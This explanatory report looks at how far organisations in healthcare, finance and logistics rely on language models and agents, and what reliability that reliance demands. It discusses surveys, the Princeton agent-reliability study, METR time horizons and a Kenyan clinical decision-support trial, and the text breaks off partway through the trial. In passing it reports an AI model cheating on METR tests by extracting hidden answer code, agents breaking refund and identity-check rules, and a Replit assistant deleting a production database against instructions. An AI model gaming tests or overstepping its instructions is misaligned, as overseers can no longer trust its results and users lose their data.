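# Reliance on language models in healthcare, finance and logistics, and the reliability it demands

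## How reliance changes the reliability a model needs

Large language models (LLMs), which underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text and produce an answer piece by piece. They may answer the same question differently on different runs. An organisation can turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a patient database or a purchasing system, so that it can carry out several steps and take actions such as placing an order. Clinics, banks and supply-chain firms now have uses for both models and agents. How reliable a model must be depends heavily on what people do with its answers and how closely they check them first.

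Relying on a model means letting its output settle or change a decision. Much everyday use doesn't meet this definition. A doctor who asks a model to summarise a guideline relies on it when prescribing from the summary, but not when opening the guideline before deciding.

There are three levels of reliance, which differ in what can stop a wrong output from taking effect. At the lowest level, the model advises and a person decides. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) describes this as a repeating cycle in which information comes in, the AI suggests an action that may be wrong, the person decides, and the person learns from the result when to trust the next suggestion. That learning is possible only if the result comes back soon enough, which in medicine and lending it often does not. At the middle level, the model decides and a person reviews, so the output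 takes effect unless someone objects. At the highest level, the model decides alone, and only automatic limits, such as a cap on order size, can stop a mistake.

Advising and deciding are hard to separate in practice. Someone who signs forty drafted care plans in an hour has formally made forty decisions, but has probably done little more than review them. An organisation can also slide from any of these levels into dependence, which is reliance so great that it could not easily do the work without the model.

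Where a person can still overrule the model, the aim is appropriate reliance, which means doing so when the model is wrong and following it when it is right. One obstacle is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because the system has mostly been right. This often leads to automation bias, which means adopting the system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) recounts a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to how people ration their attention. People skipped independent checks most when they had a lot else to think about. Okumura adds that advice from LLMs is harder to check than advice from older automated systems, because it comes with a fluent explanation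 and in the same voice whatever the subject.

Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Suppose two models each answer 98% of dosing questions correctly. One makes small errors on scattered questions, while the other makes large errors on nearly every patient with failing kidneys. The second model is less reliable because its errors could do more harm.

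*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) likewise argues, from an engineering perspective, that average benchmark accuracy measures what a system is capable of, and that a claim of reliability also needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. It applies this standard to the whole working system, including the people in it. In one of its examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. The paper also counts deferral as reliable behaviour, where a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person.

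### Who relies on models, and for what

Surveys of AI adoption tend to report one large number, which usually combines drafting and search with decisions. For example, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, reports a headline figure of 81% using AI. The better figure is the 72% who had at least one AI use in their practice, because the 81% also includes 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered.

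Physicians mostly use AI for reading and writing. The most common use is summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024, and 30% of physicians use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% use it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% two years earlier. The survey covers AI of every kind, so the share who consult a language model about a diagnosis may well be lower. But a care plan contains clinical decisions, and a physician who signs a drafted plan without reading it closely has left those decisions to the model. The survey does not measure how often that happens.

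Patients also consult chatbots without a clinician involved. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, named misuse of AI chatbots the biggest health technology hazard of 2026, according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026).

In finance, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, and that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code, including LLMs) made up 56% of the systems they reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put AI use at 75% of firms and foundation models (the large general-purpose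 models that include LLMs) at 17% of use cases. It is fairly clear that use rose, but not by how much, because both the respondents and the questions changed.

The same survey distinguishes advice from decisions more clearly than most surveys do. About 80% of firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that these two figures come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so 2% is about two firms. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

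The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider sample of 352 financial firms around the world, surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 71% used generative AI and 52% used agents, though more than half of those with agents were still running pilots. The most common uses were process automation (79%), data visualisation (75%) and software development (75%), all of which are internal. The figure for credit risk and underwriting, where a wrong output can lead to someone being refused a loan, was 54%. That figure includes pilots and all kinds of AI, including conventional scoring models, so the share using LLMs in lending decisions is at most 54% and probably well below it. Participation was voluntary, and firms already keen on AI were more likely to respond.

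None of these surveys covers logistics, so their percentages don't show how many warehousing, freight and purchasing firms let a model make decisions. The distinction between drafting and deciding still applies there, for example between a model that summarises a supplier's contract and one that reorders stock.

### Counting the errors that get through

An uncaught error is a model error that gets past every check and takes effect. Three quantities determine how many of them an organisation should expect:

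**uncaught errors = number of decisions × model error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses**

If nobody and nothing checks the output, the last term is 100%.

A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions if reviewers come to trust it and miss a larger share of its errors. Consider a hypothetical firm that makes one million decisions a year with a model that is wrong 2% of the time. The model makes 20,000 errors and reviewers miss 20% of them, so 4,000 take effect. The firm then buys a model that is wrong only 1% of the time. The new model makes 10,000 errors, but the reviewers now trust the system more and miss half of them, so 5,000 take effect.

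The firm might not notice, because a manager who tracks only the errors reviewers catch would see them fall from 16,000 a year to 5,000. To tell whether the model had improved or the reviewers had become less careful, the firm would have to recheck a sample of the cases that reviewers passed.

Better models don't generally make things worse. In the example, the improvement reduces uncaught errors as long as reviewers miss less than 40% of the model's errors. The formula can also be rearranged to give the highest error rate an organisation can accept, which is the number of uncaught errors it will tolerate divided by the product of the number of decisions and the share of errors missed. The table shows this rate for the same invented firm, assuming it tolerates 4,000 uncaught errors a year.

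| Situation | Highest affordable error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million decisions, reviewers miss 20% | 2% |
| 1 million decisions, reviewers miss 50% | 0.8% |
| 1 million decisions, no review | 0.4% |
| 5 million decisions, no review | 0.08% |
| 5 million decisions, no review, each error twice as costly | 0.04% |

Between the top row and the bottom one the requirement has become fifty times stricter, although nothing about the model has changed.

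Each step down the table reflects a change that tends to happen as reliance grows. The number of decisions rises because people who find that a tool works for one task soon use it for another. The American Medical Association found that US physicians reported an average of 1.1 AI uses in 2023 and 2.3 in 2026. At a fixed error rate, doubling the number of decisions also doubles the number of errors.

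Checking weakens partly because errors become rare. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer meets a mistake about once in fifty cases. At 0.1%, it is about once in a thousand, and careful reading feels like wasted effort. Volume also weakens checking. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance argues that financial firms now produce AI-written code too fast for manual review to remain effective. Agents are even harder to check because they may take many steps before a person sees anything. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from regulated firms said that agents challenge the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

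Some firms are also poorly equipped to check the systems they have bought. Legal 500 reports that in the 2026 UK survey, controls on data risk before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards, and that 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for the most important third-party systems. Contracts are not a way to detect mistakes, although they may settle who pays for them.

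Errors do more damage as a model moves from drafting towards deciding. A clumsy sentence in an internal memo wastes a minute, while an error in a payment instruction costs money each time, even if such errors are no more frequent. The expected loss is the number of uncaught errors multiplied by their average cost, so if that cost doubles, the error rate must halve to keep the loss the same.

An error rate measured in a test may not hold at work. Okumura gave four leading models descriptions of a correlation too weak to show that one thing caused another, and asked about it either as an academic question or as a request for practical advice. The models withheld a causal judgement in 91.7% to 100% of trials in the academic version, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% in the practical version. A one-sentence prompt to reconsider restored the caution in most cases, so the models were evidently capable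 of it. All six scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, and the drop could be smaller in a clinic or a bank. But an organisation that took its error rate from the academic questions and then used the model for advice would have put far too low a number into the formula.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an average, which doesn't show whether errors affect many people at once. The invented firm averages 4,000 uncaught errors a year. If the errors are independent of one another, nearly every year will have between 3,800 and 4,200, and the firm can budget for them. If they all come from a faulty update that arrives one year in ten, the average is the same, but the firm will have no errors for nine years and 40,000 in the tenth, which it may not survive.

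Firms that share a supplier can suffer failures at the same time. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members warned that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can produce correlated failures within and between firms, even where the underlying models differ. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined in November 2026 what happens to markets when many agents respond to similar information. Both sources describe what could happen, and neither documents an actual case, but they show why a firm cannot judge its exposure from its own error rate alone.

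The formula also omits the loss of the ability to work without the model. If staff have lost that ability, work stops when there is an outage or the product is withdrawn, but the formula doesn't count this because the model has produced no wrong answers. The loss of skill also increases a quantity that is in the formula, the share of errors missed, because staff who no longer do a task themselves become worse at spotting when the model does it badly.

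In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about loss of skills. They worried more about students and residents (70% very or somewhat concerned) than about themselves (28%). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 60% of traditional financial institutions named loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" as a risk, compared with 42% of regulators. These surveys measure concern and cannot show how much skill anyone has lost.

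Lewis Silkin reports that many UK firms rated their cloud suppliers as highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one. The FCA now expects firms to keep fallback options and to understand any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

### When an error shows, and who pays for it

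The same number of uncaught errors can be tolerable in one sector and unacceptable in another. Much depends on how soon someone notices the errors and whether anyone can still correct them. The cases below are illustrations, and real cases vary widely.

| Sector | Error | When it shows | Can it be undone? | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Wrong dose | Hours to weeks | Sometimes | Patient |
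| Healthcare | Missed diagnosis | Months or years | Often not | Patient |
| Finance | Loan to someone who cannot repay | Months, when payments stop | Partly, by recovering the debt | Lender and borrower |
| Finance | Refusal of a sound borrower | Usually never | Yes, if the applicant contests it | Applicant |
| Logistics | Order far too large | Days or weeks | Mostly, at a cost | The firm |
| Logistics | Wrong customs code | At inspection or a later audit | Duty yes, delay no | Importer |

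Of the three fields, logistics can best tolerate a model's errors, because many of them turn up at the next stock count and cost the firm that made them. That firm therefore has the information and the motive to fix the model, and it can reasonably let the model place small orders, then correct any mistakes afterwards. The exception is stock that someone urgently needs, such as a medicine, because ordering too little harms a person outside the firm.

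In healthcare, correcting a mistake after a decision takes effect often does little good, so people have to check the decision beforehand. Complacency makes them less careful about this kind of checking.

A lender finds out when it has made a bad loan, but it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A model that wrongly refuses thousands of people can therefore look excellent in the lender's records, and a reviewer who relies only on those records will come to trust it.

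Law can move the loss back towards the organisation that chose the model. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains that UK financial firms stay responsible for outcomes and cannot pass that responsibility to a vendor or a model. But people who act on financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot have no recourse if it is wrong, and only 40% of consumers realise this, The Paypers reports. US physicians ranked clear liability frameworks as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust in AI.

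## Measuring whether an agent is reliable

To use the formula for uncaught errors, an organisation needs to know how often its model is wrong. The obvious source is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. The usual score is the agent's accuracy in a single run. That score doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same task again, or cope if a customer phrased the request differently. It also gives every failure the same weight, whether the agent misnamed a folder or deleted a database.

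In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure these properties separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. An early preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, one of the study's main measures. The team corrected the mistake after readers spotted it, so the preprint's consistency scores are best ignored.

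### How the Princeton study works

One of the study's two benchmarks, τ-bench ("tau-bench"), simulates customer service. The agent exchanges messages with a simulated customer, looks up records, and can cancel bookings or issue refunds under a written policy. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the correct state. The study used 26 of the benchmark's airline tasks.

The other benchmark, GAIA, tests general assistants. Its 165 tasks require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and give a short factual answer. People typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench is much closer to the work a bank or freight company might give an agent, because it has a limited set of tools, explicit rules and transactions that cost money.

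Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

| Dimension | What it asks | How the study measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time it repeats a task? | Compares results, actions and costs across five runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Divides accuracy after the change by accuracy before it |
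| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Compares confidence with results |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Multiplies the share of tasks with violations by their severity |

The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. Results still varied because servers process requests in changing batches, which can slightly alter the arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that agents may be less reliable at the higher temperatures some tasks need.

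They then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each instruction five times to resemble real typing, with typos, abbreviations and missing words but the same meaning. In other runs, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. They also renamed database fields and changed formats, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules.

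### Consistency across repeated runs

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, then:

**outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks**

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0), and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The expression comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 scales it to between 0 and 1, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

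Two agents can both be 80% accurate on the same ten tasks and get different scores. The first always solves the same eight and always fails the other two, so every task contributes 1 and its score is 1. The second solves each task four times in five, so every task contributes 0.6² and its score is 0.36. A firm can find out which two tasks the first agent fails and give them to a person. The second agent might fail any task, so someone would have to check all its work.

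Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. Two customers in identical circumstances would get different answers, which could expose the airline to legal claims. A similarly inconsistent agent that reorders stock could order different amounts from the same sales data.

An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so a high score is not good in itself. Using only five runs per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every run will succeed all five times on about a third of tasks by luck. Its expected score over five runs is about 0.49, although its true consistency is 0.36.

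Even with this advantage, all 15 models had low outcome consistency. The newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs differ more.

The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Their use of computing resources also varied between runs, especially on GAIA, so their costs are hard to budget for.

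### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers also summarise repeated runs with two similarly named measures. **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and **pass^k** is the chance that all k succeed. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The table shows both for eight runs.

| Chance of success per run | At least one of eight succeeds | All eight succeed |
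|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9997% | 17% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 92% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99.2% |

The more lenient measure, pass@k, suits work where someone can easily pick out the successful attempt. A programmer can ask for eight versions of a function, run automatic tests on them and keep one that works. A claims department usually has no such test and acts on whatever answer it gets, so pass^k suits it better. Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting whether all k runs succeed.

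The figure of 43% assumes that the agent has the same 10% chance of failing on every task. Real failures usually cluster on harder tasks. An agent with 90% accuracy could therefore have an average pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%. It would reach 90% if it always failed the same tenth of the tasks. The Princeton study found a clear gap between pass@k and pass^k, because agents often solved a task on some attempts but not all.

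The same multiplication applies to a process with eight steps that must all go right. But Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents, because agents that run on the same model tend to fail together. A second agent that checks the first may therefore catch fewer errors than one would expect from its accuracy alone.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

The study's robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

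Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. But the fault test was fairly mild. The first retry after a fault had a 30% chance of working, the second 50% and the third 70%, so only about a tenth of the faults, or about 2% of tool calls, lasted through all three. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice and left out others, such as database migrations.

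Rewording caused more trouble. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The paper suggests this is because τ-bench allows only a narrow set of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On the open web, an agent that misreads a question slightly may begin a different search and move further from the answer with each step. If that explanation is right, a firm that tests an agent with a few tools and later gives it wider access can't assume the agent will remain as robust.

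### What stated confidence is worth

An agent's confidence is useful if it helps people decide which results to check. This requires calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. It also requires discrimination, which means that the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong.

An example from Rabanser and colleagues shows the difference. One agent always states 70% confidence, while the other states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both succeed on 70 out of 100 tasks, the first is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find the 30 failures. The second is less well calibrated, because its 95% answers are always right and its 30% answers always wrong, but a reviewer could find every failure by checking the low scores.

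The study combines both properties in the Brier score. It squares the gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averages the squares over all tasks and subtracts the average from 1. The agent that always says 70% scores 0.79, and the more discriminating one scores 0.97.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. But every model was still severely overconfident on τ-bench, where only the newer Claude models had improved, and only modestly. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

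On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved, but from a very low level. For most models, dropping the lowest-confidence tasks raised accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. This is a problem for any plan to have agents pass doubtful cases to a person, especially because τ-bench is the benchmark that looks more like office work.

The paper uses self-reported confidence because it is the only kind most customers can get. A separately trained predictor, or access to the model's internal workings, might identify failures better.

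### Broken rules and wrong refunds

An agent can score well on accuracy while breaking rules. Suppose a caller volunteers a booking reference, and the agent changes the flight correctly without verifying the caller's identity. The task counts as a success, although anyone who guessed the reference could have had the flight changed. The study therefore checked whether agents on τ-bench verified identity, charged and refunded the right amounts, avoided unauthorised changes, and followed the policy when customers pressured them.

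The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all models. This is a problem for banks and insurers, whose work depends on getting amounts right.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation on 4%, though few firms would consider them equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a separate limit that an agent must meet. They also acknowledge that using a language model to judge violations introduces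 its own errors.

The authors argue that their measures could have given warning of real incidents, such as when an AI assistant from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions not to. This is plausible, but they reached that conclusion in hindsight, by matching each incident to a measure that seemed relevant.

### Small gains over two years

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases it rose only slightly, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also improved more slowly than their accuracy. None of the three companies was clearly ahead.

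Some of this comes from how the robustness score is calculated. Tool faults and changed formats make up two thirds of the score, and most models were already close to the maximum on both, which left little room for improvement. The low consistency scores are stronger evidence of a real problem, because the models had plenty of room to improve there and mostly didn't.

### What a higher success requirement costs

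*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports the length of task that an agent can complete with a given chance of success. METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it; agents usually finish several times faster. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

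Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% sharply shortens a model's time horizon, the longest task it can be expected to complete at that rate. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon for GPT-5 and about a tenth for Opus 4.5.

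Most work in clinics and banks needs a success rate far above 80%. If GPT-5's success rate kept following the same curve, plotted against the logarithm of task length, its horizon would be about nine minutes at 90% success and half a minute at 99%. These are rough extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, explaining that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

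Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. METR replies, in effect, that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and that it expects the same at higher success levels. If so, a stricter requirement delays agents' ability to do a task but doesn't rule it out.

The length of the delay depends on how fast horizons grow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. At those rates, the 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were between ten months and two years behind their 50% horizons. But the two horizons don't always grow at the same rate. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes, though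 the measurements are so noisy that this could easily be chance.

The latest 50% values are much higher and much less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

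The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. A firm that tests its own agents faces the same risk, because an agent that passes a test without doing the work will look more reliable than it is.

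METR's tasks also differ from most of the work in hospitals, banks and warehouses. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, they involve no other agents to deal with, and few of them penalize mistakes.

METR has begun to address this by including longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026; described in Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

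Agents do worse on real work than METR's tests suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. That would put the 50% horizon at a few hours at most, compared with at least 11 hours for Sol on METR's tests. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain code. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening, and that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. Still, doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress by most standards.

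### How far the measurements can be trusted

Some critics think separate measures of reliability are unnecessary, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They are partly right about outcome consistency. An agent with accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², so the lowest possible score is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument fully holds only at perfect accuracy, and that current models fall far short of it on realistic tasks. Newer models may come close on these two benchmarks, but Rabanser and colleagues expect researchers to keep designing harder ones. Their reply is stronger on what accuracy leaves out. An agent that is right 99% of the time may still fail when a customer rewords the request, or do enormous damage in the remaining 1%.

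The authors also consider the objection that reliability isn't always desirable. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time and would be right to ignore its consistency score, but drug doses and loan decisions need to be consistent.

Faulty test items are a more practical difficulty. The paper cites an audit that found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench. It therefore uses only the 26 sound tasks and compares the results with those from the full set. On the sound tasks, accuracy rose considerably and calibration improved, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad test items don't explain why agents vary from run to run.

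Rabanser and colleagues accept that their two benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what agents do, and that they tried only one software setup per benchmark. Their study also doesn't meet the standard that Pan and colleagues set for a reliability claim. They share that aim, but argue that nobody can yet define failure or operating conditions for an agent that may meet any web page or instruction, and they offer their scores as a first step. A firm whose agent handles only one kind of request can define failure and operating conditions for its own case.

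The number of runs also limits what tests like these can show. If an agent succeeded in all 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks), and the runs were independent, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The invented firm that made a million decisions a year without review could tolerate an error rate of only 0.4%. To show that its agent met that limit, it would need about 750 independent test cases without an error.

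## Clinical advice in Kenyan primary care clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often has no specialist to consult. Since 2024 these officers have had AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to comment on their notes during a visit. Researchers have tested it on real patients, including in one of the first randomised trials of whether a language model's advice improves patients' health.

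With AI Consult, the officer makes the decision and the model checks it for mistakes, which reverses the usual order. If the model misses a mistake, the patient gets the same care as without the tool. Such a miss therefore does less harm than an error would if the model made the decision, provided that officers stay as careful as they were before. A wrong alert can still do harm if the officer acts on it.

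### What AI Consult does during a visit

The first version ran only when an officer pressed a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, and warns that overconfident clinicians tend not to ask for help.

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. Whenever an officer completes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the system sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within about three seconds. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

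OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis didn't account for the anaemia and suggested looking for its cause. The officer then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

The officer can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. Penda meant the tool to point out possible errors for a person to verify. Leaving the decision to the officer is also practical because the model has only the information the officer has typed, and can misinterpret it. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool fell outside its remit, so the officer's judgement is the main safeguard against bad advice.

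### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without it. (The paper's two groups add up to only 39,579. The headline figure seems to come from two swapped digits, which makes no difference to the results.)

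A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 on their five-point scale counted as an error. The table shows the results for March and April, after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
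| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The paper's figures imply that raters found a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits when officers had the tool and about 35% when they did not, and a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it.

When two raters reviewed the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. Because the raters didn't know which officers had the tool, their disagreement more likely hid part of a real difference than created a false one.

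A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 for officers without it. An officer who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would look careless to a rater. Some of the improvement may therefore be in what officers recorded rather than in what they did.

Penda and OpenAI also both had an interest in a good result. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters, and all but one of the authors worked for one of the two organisations. Blinding the raters and publishing the analysis code limited the room for bias, but outsiders can't check the raw data because privacy rules prevent its release.

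Korom and colleagues also compared the last colour the model gave in each category with the physicians' ratings. For officers without the tool, the researchers used alerts that the system had logged but not displayed.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours are informative, but a green tick is weak reassurance, because physicians judged that a third of the treatments that received one contained an error. An officer who took green to mean that the treatment was right would be showing automation bias. For the choice of tests, the colour was unrelated to the error rate.

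When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, reports a trial designed to measure AI Consult's effect on patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

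The trial was more independent than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

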